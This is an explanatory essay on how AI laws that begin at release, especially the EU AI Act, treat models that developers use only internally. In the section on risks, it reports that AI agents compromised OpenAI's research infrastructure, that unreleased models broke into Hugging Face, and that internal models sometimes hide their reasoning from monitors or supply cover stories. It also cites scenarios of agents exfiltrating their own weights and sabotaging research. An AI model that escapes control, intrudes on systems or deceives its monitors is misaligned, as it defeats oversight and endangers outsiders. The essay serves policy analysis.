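# Release-triggered AI regulation and models used only inside their developer

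## What a release trigger is, and what happens to a model before release

A regulatory trigger is the event that makes a legal duty begin. A building code, for example, can require an inspection when the foundations are dug or only when the tenants move in, after the concrete has set. Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) use release as the trigger, so their duties begin when a company sells an AI model, publishes it or opens it to users. A rule of this kind imposes no duties on the company before release, and none at all if the company never releases the model.

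A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. It consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the program performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, give new models to their own staff weeks or months before outsiders can use them. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released. Some of the best-known AI results of 2026 came from unreleased models. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

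### Where a trigger can sit

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards at each stage. During research, the company confines the model to sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Once staff start using the model, the company tests its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers meant it to have) and monitors its behaviour closely. The company adds safeguards against misuse at scale when it deploys the model externally. Lawmakers can attach a duty to any of these stages. External deployment can itself have two stages, because a developer may give selected customers access before it opens the model to everyone.

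A duty that begins with training reaches every model, including those the developer later shelves or keeps to itself. But at the start of a training run nobody knows quite what the model will be able to do, so there is little to test. OpenAI nonetheless endorsed a version of this trigger in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Requiring the documentation before a run continues eases the timing problem, because by then a partly trained model exists and people can examine it. OpenAI would like the documentation to become a full safety case, the kind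 of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but it calls that an aspiration.

First use inside the company is a later and more practical moment, since staff can test a model before they rely on it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. A law based on first internal use would need a date for it, but that date is unclear. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company put several snapshots of the model into provisional internal use during late-stage training, and more and more staff took them up. Training and use overlapped, with no single date on which one gave way to the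 other.

Release is easier to observe, which is a good part of its appeal to legislators, but a statute still has to define how much outside access counts as release. One definition that Pistillo cites still treats a model as internal when a few outside experts have access to it. A model with three hundred corporate customers has plainly been released, so the line has to fall somewhere between those two cases.

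A trigger can also apply to one particular use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer may not use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the idea and would also require the model to be in public use throughout the wait. Release would then be something the developer must do before using the model for its most sensitive internal work, rather than the moment when duties begin.

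### What counts as internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only by the organisation that developed it. "Internal use" means the same thing. It can end with release or last for the model's whole life. Pistillo adds that the model may work in any department, from human resources to legal to research, and that its autonomy ranges from doing small self-contained jobs to running large parts of the company's workflow.

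In the most limited internal use, an engineer asks a coding assistant to find a bug. In a more extensive use, staff hand a whole piece of work to an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, running programs and using tools as it goes. The most extensive use is AI R&D automation, in which models do the research and engineering that produce later models. In September 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its own research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist warned at the same time that faster progress was creating new dangers and called for mandatory safety rules.

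OpenAI's estimates from autumn 2026 show how far along that range the company has moved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often its agents finish research tasks with no human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
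| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate for the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, but success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. In earlier OpenAI figures, covering January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. So the agents do much of the routine research work, and people still steer the harder parts. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the computing bill of the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day each.

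The version that staff use may also differ from the one that customers eventually get. Stix and colleagues point out that an internal system may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the released one, and that some employees, or other AI systems, may have privileged access to it. A safety test of the public version may therefore not describe the version the company has already been using internally.

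### How far ahead internal models run

Pistillo notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its release in 2023. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities, was available internally for at least six weeks before it was publicly announced.

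These two numbers don't show that the gap is shrinking, because the Mythos figure is a minimum and ends with an announcement rather than a release. Counting weeks is also a poor way to measure a lead when the pace of progress changes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work with internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. At that speed, a six-week lead contains as much progress as a twelve-week lead did before. The estimate is uncertain. Depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so six weeks now would equal between about six and a half and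 seventeen weeks at the old pace. Including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, measured the lead in capability directly, using a chart from METR's assessment to calculate the daily gap between Anthropic's best internal and best public models from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by an average of about 5 points on the chart's capability index, though points do not convert neatly into months. The chart also dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the true lead was larger if a smaller team had a model earlier.

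Patel expects the gap to widen, mainly because of companies' incentives. To release a model, a company must build filters against dangerous requests, design interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, satisfy its lawyers and train the model in skills that customers want but researchers do not, such as making slides. This work takes effort away from building the next model. If the company believes that the largest rewards go to whoever reaches much more capable AI first, it starts to see release as a distraction. Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that competition might lead companies to cut back external deployment. By November 2026, according to Mills, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and reserve them for internal use.

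Their stated reason was safety rather than competition. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. A release trigger can have a perverse effect here. If a safety requirement applies only to release, a model that fails it stays inside the company for longer, and the developer can keep using it for research.

### Risks that need no release

Testing a product before sale makes sense when the main danger is to the buyer. METR's 2025 essay cites crash tests for cars, checks for choking hazards in toys and clinical trials for medical devices. METR acknowledges that the same approach prevents many harms from AI, especially those that begin with a malicious customer. But a powerful model can also harm people who never use it, and some of these harms are possible as soon as the model exists.

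Theft is the plainest of the risks that exist before release. A thief who copies the weights has the model, whether or not the developer ever meant to sell it. METR observes that this risk is unusually hard to undo. A company can switch off outside access to a released model or stop an internal use, but the weights remain worth stealing as long as they are on its computers. Preventing theft requires security, and tests of how the model answers customers do little to help.

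A second concern is that a few employees could use a very capable model for their own ideological or practical ends while nobody outside the company knows it exists. Safety tests run after months of internal use would come too late to prevent this.

The model itself may also act harmfully, by pursuing goals that nobody intended. In its January 2025 essay, METR imagined agents that sabotage research, copy their own weights out of the company's control or win over human supporters, possibly while training is still under way. There have since been cases. Help Net Security reported that on 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down a computing service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face, a platform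 for sharing AI models, that month. No customer was involved in these events. The usual remedy is to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Mills's anonymous sources claim that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or supply a cover story.

Fast automation of AI R&D is a different sort of risk because it can arise from work that goes as planned. If each model speeds up the making of the next, progress may compound, a process often called an intelligence explosion. Stix and colleagues worry that this could happen inside one company without outsiders noticing, and that the company could gather enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. The effect measured so far is much smaller but not trivial. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to help from AI.

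Outsiders can see little of what happens to a model before release. METR had more access than almost anyone else outside Anthropic, yet it could not freely use the company's unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. That commercial motive is reasonable, and it will apply to nearly everything a regulator would most want to know.

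Keeping a model in-house reduces some dangers. Far fewer people can misuse it, and METR accepts that secrecy itself gives a little protection. But "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training.

### A hypothetical model

A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare what different laws require, and when. Suppose that a developer based in California, with annual revenue above $500 million, trains a general-purpose model using 3×10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps of the training computation. That is three times the threshold for a frontier model in the California and New York laws, and thirty times the 10^25 operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The company's revenue makes it a large frontier developer under the two state laws.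 Since it is not too small to be covered by any of these laws, what it must do before release depends heavily on what triggers each law's requirements.

Staff in California start using the model for research on 1 March 2027, and colleagues in the company's EU office join them on 1 April. In version A, the developer releases the model to the public in the United States and Europe on 1 September 2027. That is six months after internal use began, the same delay as for GPT-4. In version B, the developer keeps using the model internally and never releases it.

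On 31 August the two versions are identical, including the model's weights and the people using it. Until then, a law with a pure release trigger has required nothing of the developer in either version. From 1 September it binds the developer only in version A, although the model in version B is just as capable and just as easy to steal.

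## Why European product-safety law begins at the market

The EU's AI Act takes its basic design, including its release trigger, from European rules on goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. Under those rules, a manufacturer must finish its safety work by the time it first supplies a product on the EU market. The design dates from the 1980s and was a response to a problem with trade between countries.

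### From detailed rules to essential requirements

European product laws used to spell out every technical detail, and until 1986 each one needed the agreement of every member state, so progress was slow. The *‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission's handbook for companies and authorities interpreting these laws, traces the solution to a 1979 court case about Cassis de Dijon, a French liqueur. The EU's Court of Justice held that a member state must normally admit goods lawfully sold in another, unless they fail an essential requirement such as the protection of health. Legislators concluded that only these essential requirements needed common European rules, since nothing else could justify keeping a product out.

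National ministers approved this "New Approach" on 7 May 1985. Legislation would state what a product had to achieve, and European standards bodies would work out the technical details. About 27 New Approach directives followed, compared with some 700 for industrial products under the older method, but a single one could cover a whole industry.

In 2008 the EU rebuilt the system as the New Legislative Framework. Regulation 765/2008 governs the accreditation of testing bodies and defines the CE marking, the letters found on products such as phone chargers and teddy bears. *Decision 768/2008/EC on a common framework for the marketing of products* (2008) is a template of definitions and clauses for legislators to copy into later product laws, and it does not bind companies directly. According to its recitals, ministers had already agreed in 2003 that the New Approach needed to be extended to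 new areas. In July 2021, Regulation 2019/1020 took over the rules on market surveillance, the policing of products on sale, and strengthened them for online shopping. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* page now lists 30 acts that follow the template or build on it, including the AI Act and the laws on fireworks, drones and batteries.

### From design to recall

Suppose a company makes packaging machines with software controls. One essential requirement in the EU's machinery directive is that a fault in the control software must not lead to a hazardous situation. The directive lets the company decide how to achieve that.

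A harmonised standard can show the company how to meet a requirement. European standards bodies write these specifications at the Commission's request, and following them is voluntary. If the company follows one, the authorities presume that its machine meets the matching requirement. If it uses its own solution instead, it has to prove that the solution meets the requirement, usually with the help of an outside body.

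The manufacturer must then show that the machine meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. It can run the checks itself for simple products, but for riskier ones it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the task. These bodies can become a bottleneck. There were very few of them when stricter rules for medical devices took effect in 2021, and the EU has since extended the deadlines for existing devices, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on simplifying those rules.

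The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the machine. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the rules, and no regulator awards it.

All this must be complete when the manufacturer places the machine on the market, which the European Commission calls the most decisive point in time for the application of these laws. Placing on the market means making a product available in the Union for the first time. It requires at least two parties to make an offer or agreement, after manufacture is finished, to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in the product. The transfer can be a gift or a loan. The rule applies to each individual machine rather than to the design, so a machine sold next year must meet the rules in force then, even if identical ones went on sale long ago.

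From then on, national authorities can check the machine and its paperwork. If they find a danger, they can order a withdrawal, which stops the machine from moving further along the supply chain, or a recall, which brings it back from users.

### Why the market is the hinge

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and no treaty gives it a general power over dangerous technology. For most product law it relies on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. The medical device rules also rely on a narrower public-health power, Article 168(4)(c). Article 114 has limits, and in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned tobacco advertising, partly because banning it on posters and ashtrays did nothing to help trade between countries. Drafters can avoid this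 risk by tying duties to the supply of a product.

Legislators start from the market because of the treaty, but they can also regulate products that never reach it. The EU's machinery regulation, which is also based on Article 114, covers machines that a company builds for itself.

Product law also developed to protect the consumer or worker who uses a thing that somebody else designed. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, observes that manufacturers bear the main duties in product-safety law because they control the design. Before the sale, the future user faces no danger from the product. Once the product reaches its end user, most of the harmonised rules stop applying, and other law, much of it national, governs what the user does with it. This division makes sense for a packaging machine, because workplace law protects the people around it, but it makes less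 sense when a product can harm strangers before anyone has bought it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Sales also suit regulators because they leave evidence. In one of the Blue Guide's worked examples, an American manufacturer sells an X-ray machine to a Dutch hospital on 15 March 2019, and the machine reaches customs on 5 April. The European Commission considers the machine placed on the market on 15 March, when the manufacturer accepted the order for a finished machine. For online shops, it looks at whether the seller delivers to the EU, accepts payment from customers there and uses EU languages. Customs officers can also stop goods at the border. Internal use leaves far less evidence, because it can begin gradually, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6, and no contract or shipment marks the date.

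American product-safety law is also tied to the market. Congress based the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 on its constitutional power over interstate commerce. The Act forbids companies to sell, manufacture for sale, import or distribute in commerce a consumer product that breaks a safety rule. The ban on manufacture for sale applies earlier than the European trigger, but only to goods that the company means to sell. Equipment that a company builds for its own staff falls mainly under workplace-safety law.

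### Products that a company makes for itself

European product law has long had to deal with internal use. According to the European Commission's Blue Guide, a company does not normally place a product on the market when it makes the product for its own use or hands over pre-production units for testing. The own-use exception does not apply when a particular law covers own use, as the laws on machinery, measuring instruments and civil explosives do.

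Many product laws have a second trigger, putting into service. In general product law, this means a product's first use in the Union by its end user for its intended purpose. If an employer provides a product for its staff to use, their first use counts as putting it into service.

In one of the guide's examples, a computer manufacturer gives some of its own machines to its employees on 1 February 2019, and the Commission treats this as placing them on the market that day. Cooley (2022), a law firm, pointed out that the example appears to conflict with the own-use exception, which the guide retains. The difference may be that the manufacturer makes these computers for sale. On that reading, internal use would count as placing a product on the market only if the company also sells that product. The guide has no legal force, so it cannot settle the question. Noerr, another law firm, has accused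 the Commission of claiming legislative powers it does not have when it interprets the same concept for online trade.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the older machinery directive in January 2027, treats anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use as a manufacturer. A factory that builds its own metal press therefore has to meet the same essential requirements as a firm that sells presses. This is sensible, since a press built in-house can crush a worker's hand as easily as a bought one. However, the regulation exempts machinery specially built for research and meant for temporary use in laboratories.

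A machinery-style rule would change the outcome for the hypothetical model described earlier. Duties would begin on 1 April 2027, when staff in the developer's EU office start using it, even if the developer never releases it. The rule would still not cover the preceding month of use in California, because the trigger is first use in the Union.

Hospitals have a lighter regime. They sometimes build devices that no company sells, and full certification could make that impractical. Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), on medical devices, treats a device that a hospital both makes and uses as put into service, then exempts it from most of the regulation. The exemption has conditions:

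- The device must meet the relevant general safety and performance requirements, and the hospital must make and use it under a suitable quality management system.
- The hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity or manufacture it on an industrial scale.
- The hospital must justify in its records why an equivalent device on the market would not meet its patients' needs, or not as well.
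- It must publish a declaration that identifies the device, document how it works and how the hospital makes it, and correct problems that come to light in use.

Member states may inspect the hospital and restrict particular types of device. The exemption also covers software. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) gives the example of a program that a hospital develops for its professionals to use on site. An app that patients use at home does not qualify, nor does a device that the hospital makes purely for financial reasons.

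Article 6(2) of the same regulation covers another way to avoid a sale. A company could keep a diagnostic program on its own computers and sell only the diagnoses over the internet. The program never goes on the market, but it must still comply with the regulation if the company uses it commercially to serve people in the EU.

These rules show that a legislator can regulate internal use without treating it exactly like a sale. The hospital regime is the more useful precedent for AI developers. It replaces most outside certification with internal records, a public declaration and the possibility of inspection. But its reasoning is harder to apply to AI, because it protects the hospital's own patients, while much of the danger from an internal AI model falls on people with no connection to the developer.

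### How the AI Act took over the design

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it relied partly on an old argument about trade between member states. In its published answers to questions about the Act, it still warns that separate national responses to AI could fragment the internal market.

The proposal copied almost every part of the New Legislative Framework. AI systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring staff or deciding who receives medical treatment, would count as high-risk and have to meet requirements on data quality, human oversight and other matters. Providers could rely on harmonised standards, and would have to carry out a conformity assessment and affix a CE marking. Market surveillance authorities would enforce the rules. The definition of "placing on the market" closely followed the one in Decision 768/2008. The rules would also be triggered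 by "putting into service", which the proposal defined to include a provider's own use, much as the machinery rules do.

This first draft, which classified AI systems by their intended use, did not address general-purpose models. The Council, which represents national governments, added provisions on general-purpose AI systems to its negotiating position in December 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed duties for "foundation models", a common name for general-purpose models. Providers would have had to meet these duties before making a model available on the market or putting it into service.

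Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law in 2024 with a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Teichmann describes it as a hybrid of product-safety and fundamental-rights law, with duties for model developers as well as for companies that build or use applications.

For AI systems, the negotiators kept both triggers, placing on the market and putting into service. For general-purpose models, they dropped Parliament's wording about putting a model into service, and the clause that sets out the Act's scope mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act still covers internal use, and the arguments differ for systems and models.

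### How well a model fits product law

Scholars criticised the borrowed design from the start. Teichmann credits Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius with laying the groundwork in 2021, when they objected to the proposal's product-safety orientation. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, argued in 2022 that AI is neither a product nor a one-off service, because many parties deliver and alter it over its life.

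General-purpose models strengthen the objection. Product law assesses a product against its intended purpose, and the European Commission confirms that the AI Act classifies high-risk systems the same way. But a model that can write code, give medical advice and generate images has no single purpose to assess it against. Legislators therefore classified these models by capability, using training computation as a rough proxy, but they did not change when the rules begin to apply.

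It is also hard to say when a company that further trains somebody else's model has created a new model or taken on a provider's duties. Teichmann reports that Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt consider this threshold one of the Act's most significant grey areas.

Standards have been a practical weakness. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for specifications on high-risk AI, and they missed the August 2025 deadline. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. In its own evaluation of the New Legislative Framework, the Commission found the framework effective overall but questioned its continuing relevance. It suggests exploring an update to cope with digitalisation and complex value chains, both of which are prominent in AI.

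Product law already deals with products that change, which is a good answer to part of the criticism. In the Blue Guide, the European Commission treats a software update as creating a new product when three conditions all hold. The update must alter the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk. And somebody must make the updated product available, or put it into service where the relevant law covers that. Similarly, the AI Act requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment after substantially modifying a high-risk system.

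European product-safety law already covers products built into other products. A component can count as a finished product, and the manufacturer that builds it into a larger one is responsible for the whole product but may rely on the component's assessment. Medical device law already treats some standalone software as a device.

This answer is convincing for a chatbot that its developer updates after launch, or for a model inside a hospital scanner. It is much less useful for a model that has not been released, because of the third condition for a new product. Under any law that applies only once a product reaches the market, a developer could retrain an internal model ten times, making it more dangerous each time, without creating a new product.

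## How the AI Act treats AI systems a developer builds for itself

An AI system can fall under the AI Act without being placed on the market. Article 2(1), which sets out whom the Act covers, contains four routes by which the Act could reach a system that its developer uses only in-house, though none of them mentions internal use explicitly. Legislators amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, but did not change Article 2(1).

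The fullest analysis of these routes is the chapter by Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research. Apollo studies deceptive behaviour in AI models and argues for governing internal use, so its staff have a stake in a wide reading of the Act. Still, Pistillo presents most of the chapter's conclusions as arguable. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier memorandum with the same argument, makes stronger claims. It first calls the matter an open question but concludes that a "clear-cut rule" covers both internal and external systems.

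### From a model to a system

The Act distinguishes AI systems from AI models, and its rules for each have different triggers. An AI system takes in input and infers from it how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Under the Commission's guidance on this definition, which Pistillo cites, every system needs hardware and software, including a way to enter information and get results.

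In the hypothetical case, the file of weights on the developer's servers is a model. Once engineers connect it to a chat window, the company's code and a computing cluster for experiments, they have built a system. The definition of a system does not distinguish between customers and employees as users. Almost any serious internal use involves a system, because a model without tools can do little research. General-purpose models have their own rules, so whether the Act also covers the model inside the system is a separate question.

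It is less clear where one system stops and the next begins. A developer might run thousands of research agents that share tools and pass work to one another. According to Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems call for assessing such complex and agentic systems as a whole. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by a British law firm, objects that this does not show where such a system ends. On the broadest interpretation, every device connected to the internet could belong to one system.

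### Putting a system into service for own use

The most direct way to bring these systems under the Act is to combine Articles 2(1)(a) and 3(11). The Act covers providers that put AI systems into service in the Union, wherever they are based. Putting into service means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union". A provider can be any company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. A developer that builds a research agent and gives its EU staff access seems to meet every part of these definitions.

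This is the strongest of the four routes. The words "own use" would have little purpose if they excluded a company that uses what it has built, and EU machinery law already treats a press that a factory builds and uses itself as being for own use. Slaughter and May regards both of the Act's main triggers for providers as reasonably well established in EU law, though it does not discuss internal use.

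The Act does not define "supply". The word usually suggests one party giving something to another, but this is a weak objection to applying the Act to systems a developer builds for itself, because the definition of "putting into service" includes supply for own use. Pistillo reads "supply" as "making available", the meaning it has in other EU product laws.

An internal tool's intended purpose is a little harder to establish, because under the Act it depends on what the provider has written in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and an internal tool may have hardly any of these. Pistillo argues that a provider gives a system a purpose by intending to use it in-house. That seems right, because otherwise a developer could avoid the Act by writing nothing down. A research agent might still be exempt under Articles 2(6) and 2(8), which cover research and development and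 apply regardless of how the system would otherwise fall under the Act.

### A broad reading of "placing on the market"

Article 2(1)(a) also covers providers that place AI systems on the market. Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), this means first supplying a system for use or distribution on the Union market as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the provider charges for it.

Pistillo argues that a developer whose EU employees use an internal system for their work would have placed it on the market. If "supply" means making available, a company can supply a system to its own staff. The Commission's Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation extends the term to goods a company uses in its own business.

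This strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market", which does not cover a company using its own product. The Blue Guide, which Pistillo relies on for "commercial activity", also requires an offer or agreement between at least two parties. And the deforestation regulation can support the opposite conclusion, because it shows that legislators can say so explicitly when they want to cover a company's own business.

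The broad reading would also make the own-use trigger almost redundant. Pistillo accepts that the only remaining difference would be that putting into service also covers use outside business. The Act also words the two triggers differently, using "on the Union market" for one and "in the Union" for the other, and courts usually assume that such differences are meaningful. This argument matters little for systems, because the own-use trigger leads to the same result. It matters more for general-purpose models, which have no own-use trigger.

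### The developer as deployer

Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers that are established or located in the Union. Under Article 3(4), a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. This definition does not prevent one company from being both the provider and the deployer of the same system.

Pistillo suggests that engineers in the EU office of a foreign developer could be deployers if they use a coding agent built overseas. The company seems more likely to be the deployer, because the engineers use the agent under its authority. American companies often run their European offices through a separate subsidiary. The subsidiary would then be the deployer, and the parent would have put the system into service by supplying it "directly to the deployer", so the words about own use would not be needed.

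This route is worded broadly, but it may not apply on its own. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission interprets "use" as use at any point after a system has been placed on the market or put into service. On that reading, a developer becomes a deployer only after one of those triggers has applied. The route also brings only a deployer's duties, which are lighter than a provider's.

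### Output used in the Union

Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union when people in the Union use the output of their system. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that runs a research system abroad and shares the system's findings with staff in the EU, who use them in their work. The Act's recitals describe output as including predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, so a research result or a block of code should count as output.

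Slaughter and May finds the provision on AI output used in the EU much less clear than the triggers for providers. Legislators included it partly to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing the results back. But the wording is much broader, and the firm warns that a single piece of AI-generated content, made in the United States and shared on social media in Europe, could bring the original provider under the Act. The Commission has tried to narrow the provision in its transparency guidelines, which state that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not be enough on its own to trigger the transparency duties.

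That guidance would not help a developer that deliberately emails an agent's findings to its Paris office. The Act's wording covers this case quite well, though a court could decide that the case is too different from the problem the legislators had in mind.

If an internal agent in California writes code that later runs in a product sold in Europe, the product's European customers arguably use the agent's output. Read literally, the provision would then cover most internal coding agents at any company that sells software in the EU. A court may not accept so broad a reading, which makes this route weaker than its wording suggests.

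### What location changes

Location matters a lot for a developer based outside the EU. The table leaves out the broad reading of "placing on the market", which would give the same answers as "own use".

| Situation | Own use in the Union | Deployer in the Union | Output used in the Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use is in California and no results reach the EU | No | No | No |
| All use is in California and EU staff receive results | No | No | Probably |
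| EU staff log in to the system | Probably | Probably | Probably |

In the hypothetical case, the system is outside the Act throughout March 2027, as long as staff in California do not send its results to Europe. It probably comes within the Act on 1 April, when colleagues in the EU office start using it. This is true whether the developer releases the system in September (version A) or never releases it (version B).

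Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". If an engineer in Dublin types questions into a system that runs on servers in California, the use seems to happen in Dublin. The location is less clear if the engineer gives an agent a task and the agent then works alone on those servers for three days.

An American developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by keeping its EU staff away from the system and its results, but those employees then lose the company's best tools. A French or German developer cannot avoid the uncertainty this way, because it is a deployer established in the Union wherever its servers are.

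### What the Act requires of an internal research agent

Coming within the Act creates few duties by itself, because the demanding rules for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. As the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain, a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs outside assessment, because it helps keep such a product safe, or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III.

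Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples of the uses listed in Annex III. The list has no entry for AI research, software engineering or training new models. Arthur Cox points out that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. An agent that designs and trains more capable models is therefore not high-risk under Annex III.

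Three lighter sets of rules could still apply to it:

- **Prohibited practices.** Article 5 bans certain uses of AI outright, and few of them have anything to do with research. But since 2 December 2026 the ban has included putting into service a system that readily produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if it lacks adequate safeguards. A developer that gives EU staff an image generator with its filters removed could break this rule.
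- **AI literacy.** Providers and deployers must take measures to help their staff understand AI. The Digital Omnibus softened this duty, and companies no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.
- **Transparency.** Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to put machine-readable marks on the content it generates. Employees who log in to a research agent already know what it is. The marking rule, on its face, could cover reports that the agent writes for colleagues, which would be of little use to anyone.

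None of these rules deals with stolen weights, sabotage by an agent or fast automation of AI R&D. Providers of AI systems must report serious incidents only for high-risk systems. Even if the developer's EU staff had been running the unreleased models that broke into Hugging Face, the rules for systems would have required no report, though the rules for general-purpose models include their own reporting duty. Slaughter and May similarly observes that the cyber risks of frontier models and agents are not the Act's direct focus.

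AI systems within the Act's scope are subject to supervision. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, is also the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can demand information, order a company to give it access to a system and inspect premises in the Union. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. The office could use these powers to learn a good deal about internal use, which outsiders rarely see. However, the powers exist to enforce the Act's duties, few of which apply to a research agent.

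A developer can also make an internal system high-risk by describing it too broadly. In the general principles of its non-binding draft guidelines, the European Commission treats high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider's instructions and other documents present the system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude those uses. An all-purpose assistant offered to every department, including human resources, could easily meet this description. A developer can respond by limiting the system to research and engineering in all its documents, as long as staff use it only for that work.

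### An internal hiring tool

Suppose the same developer builds a much simpler system that ranks job applicants for its EU office. It never sells the tool, and only its recruiters use it. Hiring is an Annex III use, so the tool is high-risk unless an exception applies, for example if it does not materially influence hiring decisions. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasons before putting the system into service.

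Without the exception, the developer has to manage the tool's risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical records and logs, and arrange human oversight. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) also lists transparency and registration in an EU database. The developer must also carry out a conformity assessment, often without an outside body. Moving the tool to California would not remove these duties, because the rule on output was meant to stop developers from sending European applications abroad and bringing the rankings back.

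The Act therefore imposes far more requirements on a program that sorts CVs than on an agent that builds the next frontier model. This makes sense for a law meant to protect people assessed by AI systems, since a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether the employer bought the tool or built it. But a law aimed at the risks of internal research would need to be stricter about the agent.

The duties for the hiring tool were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems connected with regulated products have until 2 August 2028. A system already in service when its date arrives has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A developer that starts using its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it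 doesn't significantly change the design.

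## How the AI Act treats general-purpose models kept in-house

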